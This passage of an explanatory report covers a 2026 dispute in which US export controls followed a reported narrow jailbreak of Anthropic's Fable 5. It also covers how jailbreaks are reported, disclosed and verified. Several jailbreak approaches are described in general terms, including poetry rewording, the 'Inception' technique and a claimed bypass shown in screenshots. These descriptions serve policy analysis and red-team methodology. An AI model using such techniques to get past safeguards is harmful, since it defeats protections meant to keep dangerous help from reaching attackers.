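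Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Officials call such a notice an "is-informed" letter. Kessler told the House committee that these letters, unlike licence decisions, do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one had no interagency review.

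Applying these powers to a chatbot was new. Fable 5's users send text to Anthropic's computers and receive text back, but they never possess the model. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated this kind of remote access to software as outside export controls, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

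### What officials said about Anthropic's response

Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and previously the administration's AI "czar", gave the fullest public defence of the decision on Saturday, 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that Amodei had refused both to fix the bypass and to withdraw the model, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly". It wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Sacks introduced this account as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government.

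Unnamed officials were harsher, and one complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic first responded that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, but two days earlier a source close to the company had told Axios only that the government did not object.

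Anthropic's public statement on 12 June does not settle whether it refused to offer a repair. The statement called the order a misunderstanding and disputed that "a narrow potential jailbreak should be cause for recalling a commercial model", but a company could hold that view and still offer a repair. According to Anthropic's sources, the company told the administration that day that the technique was simple and worked on other models. Administration officials could easily have taken this as a refusal.

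The two sides were also judging different things. Sacks argued that a bypass allowing someone to operate a cyberweapon must be serious, so he was judging what Fable 5's safeguards were holding back, while Anthropic was describing what the researchers had actually obtained. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. On that view, Anthropic's observation that weaker models could find the same flaws was not reassuring, because officials were worried about what else Fable 5 might do. To support that worry, they needed evidence that the same technique could unlock Fable 5's stronger abilities, and they did not publish any at the time.

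### Earlier disputes over Mythos

The Amazon report may not have been the only cause. Anthropic released Mythos to a small group of companies in April and later gave the government a list of 111 other trusted organisations that would receive access, which the administration approved. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

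Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, also reports, citing one unnamed person, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion did influence the decision, it would help explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well, since someone who already has the less guarded version doesn't need to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Another explanation is that the two products share a model.

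Anthropic had also fought the Pentagon over military use of its models, and the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks wrote that anyone linking the directive to that dispute was wrong. Five weeks before the directive, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had similarly written, in a post on X quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026), that Trump and his administration were "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI and cybersecurity. Her post was not about Fable 5, which Anthropic had not yet released.

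### Objections from security professionals and Congress

On Sunday, 14 June, security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, published an open letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. They asked the government to lift the controls and commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks. They argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They also argued that the bypass had only enabled a security review of code, which they did not consider an offensive ability.

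Counts of the signatories differ because people kept signing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* counted 54 when the letter appeared. On Monday, Reuters reported more than 80 and Kahn about 100. SC Media reported more than 100. The signatories included people at Nvidia, Adobe and Google.

The number of signatures is good evidence that many defenders objected to losing the models, but much weaker evidence about the Amazon technique. Moussouris, who signed, wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report, so they were relying on her description and Anthropic's. They could judge from their own work whether other models were good at finding flaws, but they couldn't tell whether the researchers had obtained more than Anthropic acknowledged.

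Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, questioned the administration's motives in a statement to CyberScoop, reported in *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. He accepted that restrictions on exporting advanced models might sometimes be justified, but wanted a transparent process with consistent rules. He pointed out that the administration had repeatedly been willing to weaken other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic, which he said raised serious questions about whether the decision came from "objective national security concerns or something else". Warner offered no direct evidence of another motive, and the earlier concern about who had access to Mythos gives the administration a security reason unrelated to the Pentagon dispute. But the government kept both the letter and its evidence private, so outsiders had little basis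 for testing either explanation.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend and met Commerce Department officials on Monday, 15 June. By Tuesday the talks were deadlocked, according to Herrera and Nolan. Journalists reported that officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. By Thursday, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak posed a serious danger.

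President Trump sounded friendlier toward Anthropic than his officials did. In an interview released on 19 June, he said the company had "behaved very responsibly" after the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

Mythos 5, the less guarded model, returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the model's licence requirement. Anthropic announced that the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Restoring it first makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model, because Anthropic knew who the Mythos customers were. Fable 5 was open to the public, so its safety depended much more on the safeguards the researchers had bypassed.

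On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the decision to his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had also added the new classifier and promised the government earlier access to future models and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Fox Business said it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

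Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed its other partners.

Fable 5's users were without access for 19 days, from the evening of 12 June to 1 July, but news reports give different lengths for the suspension. Fortune (2026) says two weeks, which fits only the wait for the first Mythos 5 customers, from 12 to 26 June. Cyber Security News (2026) says 18 days, which is how long the export controls lasted, from 12 to 30 June.

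Relations improved after that. In early September, Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic", and explained that the company had done what the administration asked (*Lutnick*, 2026). The government also kept the option of acting the same way again. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next AI company cooperate with a voluntary process, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

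## How are narrow jailbreaks reported, and who accepts the reports?

Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and a partner, so it could take its researchers' finding directly to the company. A stranger who found the same bypass in June 2026 would have had to report it by email. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty paid only for universal jailbreaks that extract biological information, and this one was narrow and concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic's public security bounty paid for flaws in its software and infrastructure but not for jailbreaks.

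In July, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which did not have to be universal. The table compares this programme with the other main channels. The dates show when the terms applied. An NDA (non-disclosure agreement) is a contract that forbids the finder to reveal certain information.

| Channel | Accepts narrow jailbreaks? | Pays for jailbreaks? | Requires an NDA? | Allows publication? |
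|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's universal-jailbreak bounty (March 2026) | No | Up to $35,000 | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber programme (August 2026) | Yes, for cybersecurity | No | No | Yes, at an agreed time |
| Anthropic's email address (May 2026) | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty (July 2026) | Possibly, as a "partial win" | Up to $50,000 | Yes | Only with OpenAI's consent |
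| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Rarely, case by case | Up to $7,500 | Not stated at launch | Not stated at launch |
| Google's, Meta's and SpaceXAI's security programmes (August 2026) | No | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic gives the people it accepts into its bounty a list of harmful biology questions and free access to a model with its latest classifiers. According to the programme's page, Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. It grades them with an internal rubric and has sole discretion over the result.

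OpenAI's standing programme also concerns biology. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. An earlier round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts at its discretion for partial wins, such as a technique that works on two questions, but the finder cannot know the amount beforehand.

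Both companies offer money for universal jailbreaks, which outsiders are less and less likely to find. CNAS notes that testers of Anthropic's newest classifiers found only non-universal ones. If safeguards keep improving, more of the people who find a jailbreak will have one that neither company has promised to pay for.

If Anthropic paid for all of these, it could spend money and reviewers' time on many small bypasses that give an attacker nothing, because Fable 5's safety margin is so wide. That is a reasonable argument for basing payment on how much harm a jailbreak enables, but not for excluding narrow jailbreaks, since they can enable a lot of harm.

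### Channels that take narrow jailbreaks

Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak to the Fable 5 programme without signing an NDA, according to an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers by Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, chief executive of FAR.AI. The finder may publish the jailbreak after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may report it to any other developer whose models it affects.

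Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise these terms and ask why Anthropic does not offer them for biological and chemical jailbreaks. They say the government's suspension of Fable 5 gave Anthropic a strong incentive to show that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks, while nothing similar had happened in biology. Anthropic may also be more secretive about biology because it considers a leak there more dangerous. That would justify keeping a working jailbreak confidential, but it is a weaker reason to keep quiet about one that no longer works.

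Someone who finds a jailbreak unrelated to cybersecurity can still email Anthropic. In the May 2026 rules of its public security bounty, Anthropic asks for enough detail to replicate the problem, and promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. However, these promises are about "vulnerabilities", and the rules place jailbreaks outside the programme, so it is unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak gets the same protection. That protection matters because trying to get harmful output from a model normally violates the developer's usage policy. The right address is also uncertain, since a December 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gave a different one.

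OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty mainly covers problems other than jailbreaks, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent. When it launched the programme in March 2026, OpenAI (2026) declared jailbreaks out of scope, but it may still reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and OpenAI can fix it with specific, separate steps. It will not pay for a jailbreak that only makes a model swear or repeat what a search engine would find. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $7,500.

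A bypass like Amazon's would probably have failed this test. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work, so it would be hard to argue that the bypass led directly to harm. The repair condition also excludes some serious findings, because the jailbreaks hardest to fix are the least likely to have a specific remedy.

People who find a jailbreak can also report it to a third party. In 2024, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, launched 0DIN, a bounty programme that covers jailbreaks of other companies' models.

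### Developers that exclude jailbreaks

As of August 2026, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes, according to AI Frontiers. These programmes deal with conventional security problems, such as a flaw that lets one user into another's account.

Google's stated reason is that fixing problems with a model's content "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". A security team can usually fix a login page by itself, but changing what a model will discuss may also involve the people who train it and those who write its policies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree that the work has to take long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

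The Fable 5 case offers some support to both sides. Anthropic announced a classifier against the Amazon technique after only 18 days, but the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and reducing such errors may take much longer. A slow repair is not a good reason to refuse a report, because the developer still needs to know about the jailbreak, if only to watch for people using it.

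Google instead directs people to the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of them. One lets a user give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, and the other is a legal form for explaining why the content is unlawful in the user's country. Both are for complaints about a particular answer, and neither has a place to describe the technique that produced it. This is a serious gap for narrow jailbreaks, because the answer may look like ordinary work and only the earlier refusal shows that anything went wrong.

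SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

### NDAs, grading and silence

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also criticise the programmes that do accept jailbreaks, most strongly for their NDAs. Anthropic's bounty forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme without consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither company clearly allows a participant to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. The terms also appear to bar a participant who finds a serious bypass from telling a government official about it, as Amazon's chief executive did in June.

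Their second complaint is that developers grade the reports themselves, often with unpublished rubrics. A developer that boasts of surviving outside attacks has a reason to rate a successful one as minor. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, but Gleave writes that even these developers, while they listen to its reports, dispute the severity and set their own timetable for repairs. He and Barton-Cooper want developers to publish their rubrics and let finders appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and it would have to include the decision in published statistics.

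Gleave has a stake in the criticism, because FAR.AI might gain work from a system that relied more on outside experts. Anyone can check the complaint about NDAs against Anthropic's published rules, but the claim that developers underrate findings is harder to check because the NDAs keep most of the graded reports private.

The third complaint is that some reports get no answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may fear liability, since a written record of a known risk could help someone who later sues for negligence. Legal scholars raised this possibility in 2024. This motive is plausible, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that it explains SpaceXAI's silence, and having too few people to read reports would produce the same result.

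Many people who dislike the official channels post their jailbreaks on X instead, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that some people hoard the new ones they find. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate channels that pay well, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

### The case for secrecy before a fix

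Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that if someone publishes a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, anyone with an account can use it immediately. Under their proposal, an NDA would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a deadline had passed. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers.

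Secrecy also lowers a jailbreak's severity rating on the draft scale that Anthropic published in July 2026. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for how easily an attacker could obtain it. This makes sense if only the reporter knows the technique, but the score may understate the risk if someone else can find it independently.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) describes how Anthropic will handle flaws that its models find in other organisations' software. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, and other flaws after 45. If the software's maintainers do not reply, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days. It shortened the deadlines because models now help write repairs and different models increasingly find the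 same flaws independently.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy gives others 30 days to repair a serious flaw. The policy does not generally cover reports that outsiders send to Anthropic, so participants in the company's jailbreak bounty have no date after which they may publish.

People who run vulnerable software often have to install a patch themselves, so they need to hear about the flaw. Fable 5 runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and its users do not have to install anything when a classifier changes. This difference partly justifies an indefinite NDA. But the NDA also withholds information about past jailbreaks that customers and governments need to judge how far they can rely on the safeguards.

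### Coordinated disclosure for software

Barton-Cooper and Gleave instead recommend coordinated disclosure, in which a finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed time for repair. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has organised this for software since 1988. It takes the finder's report, contacts the companies whose products have the flaw, and helps them agree on a repair and a publication date. It then publishes an advisory. No single company can keep the flaw secret indefinitely, because CERT/CC also knows about it.

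CERT/CC has already handled some jailbreaks in this way. In January 2025 it published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), about a jailbreak of one model. Three months later, its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covered two techniques that worked with almost the same wording on services from many companies. One technique, which its finder called "Inception", affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

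CERT/CC notified most of the companies on 6 March 2025 and published its advisory 50 days later, on 25 April. Meta had 38 days' notice, and X, which CERT/CC listed as the company behind Grok, had 17. The advisory's general text mentions statements from various vendors and changes that block the jailbreaks, but its list of seven companies includes a statement only from DeepSeek. CERT/CC recorded the status of the other six as unknown.

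DeepSeek replied that Inception was a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its system's architecture, and CERT/CC listed the company as "not affected". Yet the same advisory includes DeepSeek among the services on which Inception worked. In ordinary software, a company counts as affected if its product contains the faulty code. DeepSeek seems to have accepted that the technique could get past its safeguards but denied that this was the kind of flaw CERT/CC handles.

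### Where the comparison with software fails

A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing particular lines of code and then test whether the attack still works, but a jailbreak may have no equivalent fix. The Spokesman-Review reports that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing requests as poetry. One of the researchers, Piercosma Bisconti, said that almost any other change of style could work too. A classifier trained to recognise harmful poems would stop one version of the attack but perhaps few of the others.

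This makes it hard to say when a developer has fixed a jailbreak. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an automated Greek news post from 5 December, relays a complaint from a security researcher who had reported Inception to Anthropic. The company marked it "resolved", but the researcher says the same prompts worked on Claude again shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch in November, and that Anthropic did not answer his reports. This is one person's account, reported second-hand and without a reply from Anthropic. If it is accurate, Anthropic may never have fully blocked the technique, or the fix may not have carried over to newer models. A coordinator that closes a case when the developer announces a fix would miss both problems.

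Some software flaws are also slow to repair. Anthropic expects its 30-day deadline to be too short for flaws that require changes to an internet protocol, and plans to negotiate a timetable for those. A coordinator could treat jailbreaks the same way, with a deadline for the developer to reduce the risk and a later test of whether the technique still works.

The number of affected companies creates a second difficulty. When many products share a piece of faulty code, CERT/CC can ask each company whether it uses that code. A jailbreak has to be tried on each model, because no list of components shows which models it works on. The companies also cannot install a common patch, because their models and classifiers differ. The coordinator can wait for the slowest company, which may keep the technique secret for a long time, or publish earlier and expose that company's model.

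A coordinator would also have to decide whether a narrow jailbreak deserves an advisory. The three jailbreaks in the 2025 advisories were broad, but CERT/CC still rated Inception and its companion low in severity on their own. A bypass that gets a model to review code might affect every coding assistant without giving an attacker any new information.

### Shared reporting systems

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (March 2025) summarised a proposal by 34 authors for a standard report form, legal protection for good-faith research, bounties for flaws in AI systems, and a central body to coordinate reports. In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, the first part of the proposal to become working software.

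*FLARE-AI* (2026) presents a tool for reporting flaws, based on an audit of 12 existing reporting systems and consultation with 49 experts at 32 organisations. The audit showed that researchers often do not know what to report or where, and that recipients seldom pass reports on. The tool asks the finder a few questions and can send one report to several recipients, so the finder does not have to fill in a separate form for each company.

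Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that at launch FLARE-AI delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Reports can go to CERT/CC, where specialists review each one and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the companies concerned. CERT/CC can also give a flaw a CVE ID, a number from the standard public catalogue of security flaws, so that everyone can refer to the same problem, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Someone with a narrow jailbreak can therefore get an independent review, but developers don't have to act on its findings.

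Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to AI Frontiers. In principle, a jailbreak reported to Anthropic could reach Google this way, even though Google's own programme would have rejected it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement, because someone who reports a jailbreak currently can't tell whether the report went beyond the first company.

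They would eventually prefer an independent clearinghouse that accepts reports all year, grades them by a common standard and notifies every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. Developers would fund the rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish how long each model's repairs took. It would need developers to cooperate, and those that now exclude jailbreaks have the least reason to join.

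The US government has planned a clearinghouse under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that this body could have signed off on Fable 5's release, but did not yet exist when Anthropic released the model a week after the order. Officials criticised Anthropic for not waiting. A clearinghouse that only approved models before release would not have given Amazon's researchers anywhere to send their finding.

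## How is a reported jailbreak reproduced and checked?

A jailbreak report usually contains a prompt, the model's answer and the finder's view of how bad it is. To judge that view, a checker must first establish whether the named model wrote the answer and whether it will do so again. The checker must then find out whether the answer is correct and usable, whether other tools could have produced it, and how much of the work the finder did. This order saves effort because the later checks are pointless if a different model wrote the answer.

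### A claim based on screenshots

On 10 June 2026, the day after Fable 5 launched, the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, known for jailbreaking new models, claimed on X to have "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what Pliny said was Fable 5's system prompt.

Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of these answers, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It said Pliny had got past the model's conversational refusals but not the separate classifiers, which are the main protection against the most dangerous uses. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards.

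A screenshot may not show which model wrote the text, what came earlier in the conversation or how many attempts failed first. Most readers also can't tell whether the chemistry is right. Anthropic could check its own records, but SecurityWeek's article does not explain how the company worked out which answers came from another model. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* noted that no independent verification of either side's position was available.

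The claim may still have helped alarm the Trump administration. CyberScoop reports that the administration was alarmed by the Amazon report and by another researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release. CyberScoop does not name the researcher, but the timing fits Pliny.

### Which model answered?

A reported jailbreak of Fable 5 is unusually hard to check, because blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, which may answer them. Someone could ask Fable 5 a dangerous-sounding question, get a reply from Opus 4.8 and conclude that the safeguards had failed when they had worked as intended. Anthropic notifies users of the switch, but a cropped screenshot can omit the notice.

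*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the same difficulty for people running ordinary benchmarks. The testing company Artificial Analysis included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's results, so the scores reflect both models. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included those answers and a second that counted every refusal as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over midway. The system recorded each switch in a separate log event, so a tester who saved only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

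The quality of an answer often doesn't show which model wrote it. Opus 4.8 can find the flaws in the Amazon report too, so a correct list of them could have come from either model. A checker needs the log that identifies the model behind each response. The checker also needs the date, because a developer can change a classifier at any time without changing the model's name.

### Does the result repeat?

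A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that fails once may work on the next attempt. If a finder reports one success in 20 tries, the observed success rate is 5%, but the true rate could be far from that. Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate at least 95% of the time.

| Successes | Tries | Observed rate | 95% confidence interval |
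|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
| 5 | 100 | 5% | 1.6% to 11% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 3.7% to 6.5% |

If the true success rate were at the bottom of the first range, 20 tries would produce at least one success only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the top, they would produce no more than one success about as rarely. An attacker would need four tries on average at the top of the range and several hundred at the bottom, where monitoring would have many more chances to detect the attack.

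These figures also depend on the finder having counted every attempt. Someone who tries 200 prompts and posts only the one that worked has not shown a 100% success rate. A checker can avoid this problem by setting the number of attempts in advance and reporting all of them.

To support a claim that a safeguard nearly always works, testers need many more tries. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Suppose testers run the technique n times and the classifier blocks it every time. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be 0.99 to the power n. Testers who want that chance to be no more than 5% need:

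n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

That means 299 tries, or about 300. With 100 tries and no failures, the results would support only a claim of blocking over 97%, and a single failure would raise the number of tries needed for the 99% claim to 473. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of trials, but it mentions that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, though too little to help an attacker. If Anthropic saw such cases in its tests and counted them as failures, it needed more than 300 tries.

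The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, but repeated tries of one prompt may not be. A classifier will usually give identical text the same score, so 300 runs of one request on one file could amount to little more than a single test of the classifier that screens requests. Testers learn more by varying the files and the wording. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, argues in its report AI 800-3 that evaluations are statistically sounder when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing the results. For a jailbreak, that would include stating what changed between tries.

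A reported jailbreak may be real even if a checker can't reproduce it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that turns published attacks into standard software modules and runs them all in one fixed test setup. Its results show that a way of packaging a request can work on one model and be almost useless on another. A checker who uses a newer model, or the same model with an updated classifier, is therefore not testing the same thing as the finder.

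Laboratories also need to agree on which attack they are repeating. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has published a classification that puts each single-message attack in exactly one category. It is partly meant to help benchmark developers reproduce a test and explain its failures, which matters to organisations that have to demonstrate their safety checks under new AI rules.

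### Is the answer correct and usable?

Many early studies counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model did not refuse. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues showed that this exaggerated the danger, because many jailbroken answers were vague or wrong. They also found that techniques good at overcoming refusals tended to make the model less capable.

The StrongREJECT rubric scores a refusal 0 and other answers from 0 to 1 according to how specific and convincing they are. Researchers still use it, usually with a language model as the grader. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, for instance, used Claude Sonnet 4 to apply the rubric to answers from 23 models and counted only a perfect score as a success. A study that accepted 0.5 could report a higher success rate from the same answers, so a success rate is hard to interpret without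 the threshold.

A convincing answer can also be wrong. To measure correctness directly, Nikolić and colleagues (*The Jailbreak Tax*, 2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then jailbroke them. The models answered, but some techniques reduced their accuracy by as much as 92%. Cunningham and colleagues' results show a smaller drop on hard science questions.

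Automated graders make mistakes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras et al., 2025) found that changing only the style of an answer could raise a grader's false-negative rate, the share of harmful answers it passes as safe, by up to 24 percentage points. When harmful answers were deliberately altered to deceive the graders, some graders passed all of them. Graders can also give answers too much credit, as they did with padded answers in Anthropic's 2025 bounty.

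MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes using a single evaluator for answers to both plain requests and jailbreaks. This prevents a difference between two evaluators from looking like an effect of the attack. The problem that Eiras and colleagues found remains, because an attack may change the style of the answers and so cause the evaluator to make different errors on them.

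*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes the modules that 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, uses to rate an output from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content it contains. A high score is a good reason for an expert to read the answer, but a recipe with a high score can still fail because of one wrong quantity.

Software exploits are easier to check because a checker can run one against an isolated copy of the vulnerable program and see whether it works. Nobody should test instructions for a nerve agent by following them, so checkers in chemistry and biology depend much more on expert judgement. Even a working software exploit may only crash a program in a laboratory, while a real intruder would also have to reach the program and get past other defences.

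### Could other tools have produced it?

Anthropic reran the tasks in the Amazon report on other models. It reported that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and named three of those models. Every model it tested, including the eight it named, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

| Model | Named as finding the same vulnerabilities | Named as reproducing the exploit demonstration |
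|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes |

A "No" means only that Anthropic did not name the model, which may still have found the flaws. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that "many" models found the flaws and "every" model produced the demonstration, so results may have differed between the two tasks. Writing a demonstration can be easier if the tester has already told the model where the flaw is, but Anthropic does not say whether its testers did.

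The comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the Amazon report gave an attacker little that other models couldn't provide. If Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, can write the same demonstration, an attacker doesn't need to jailbreak Fable 5 for it. One success per model is enough to show that the demonstration can be written without Fable 5.

Anthropic's test is much weaker evidence about effort, because Anthropic does not report how many tries each model needed, what prompts and hints its testers used, or how many false alarms came with the real flaws. If Fable 5 succeeded on its first try and Haiku 4.5 on its fiftieth, both could "produce the same demonstration", but Fable 5 would still save an attacker time.

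The larger gap is that Anthropic's announcement does not mention trying the same wording on code with flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos, which is true of the outputs it describes, but a task that every model passes can't show how much stronger the best one is.

Such a test would be fairly simple to design. Testers would collect flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 does not, then give the code to Fable 5 with the wording from the report. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so if Fable 5 repeatedly failed to find the flaws, its safeguards would be the likely reason. If it found them, the technique would be more serious than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic may have run a similar test with the government in June, but has not published the results.

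### Known, planted and unknown flaws

The difficulty of the target depends partly on where the flaw came from. Some of the flaws in the Amazon report were in open-source code and already had CVE numbers, according to Moussouris at Luta Security, and the researchers had planted the others in new code.

A model's success with a known flaw is the weakest evidence of its ability. Its training data may have included a description of the flaw, or even the fix, in which case its answer comes partly from memorized text. An attacker could look up the same information. The test can still show that a safeguard allowed a task it should have blocked.

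When researchers plant flaws in new code, the model can't simply recall them from its training data. Because the researchers know where the flaws are, they can count how many the model finds and how many false alarms it raises. But they also choose how difficult the test is, and a textbook mistake in a short file is much easier to find than a flaw that depends on how several parts of a large program interact.

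Finding a previously unknown flaw in widely used software is the strongest evidence, since human reviewers have missed it and an attacker could use it immediately. It also takes the most work to confirm, because there is no known answer to check it against. *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that by late May 2026, Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos to find more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects, and that people were still analysing them six weeks after the project began.

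Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic reports that Amazon's researchers used Fable 5 to find any previously unknown flaws. Finding one would not prove on its own that the bypass gave an attacker something new, because another model might find the same flaw. The checker would have to run the same comparison with other models, preferably before the flaw became public and entered their training data.

### How much did the human add?

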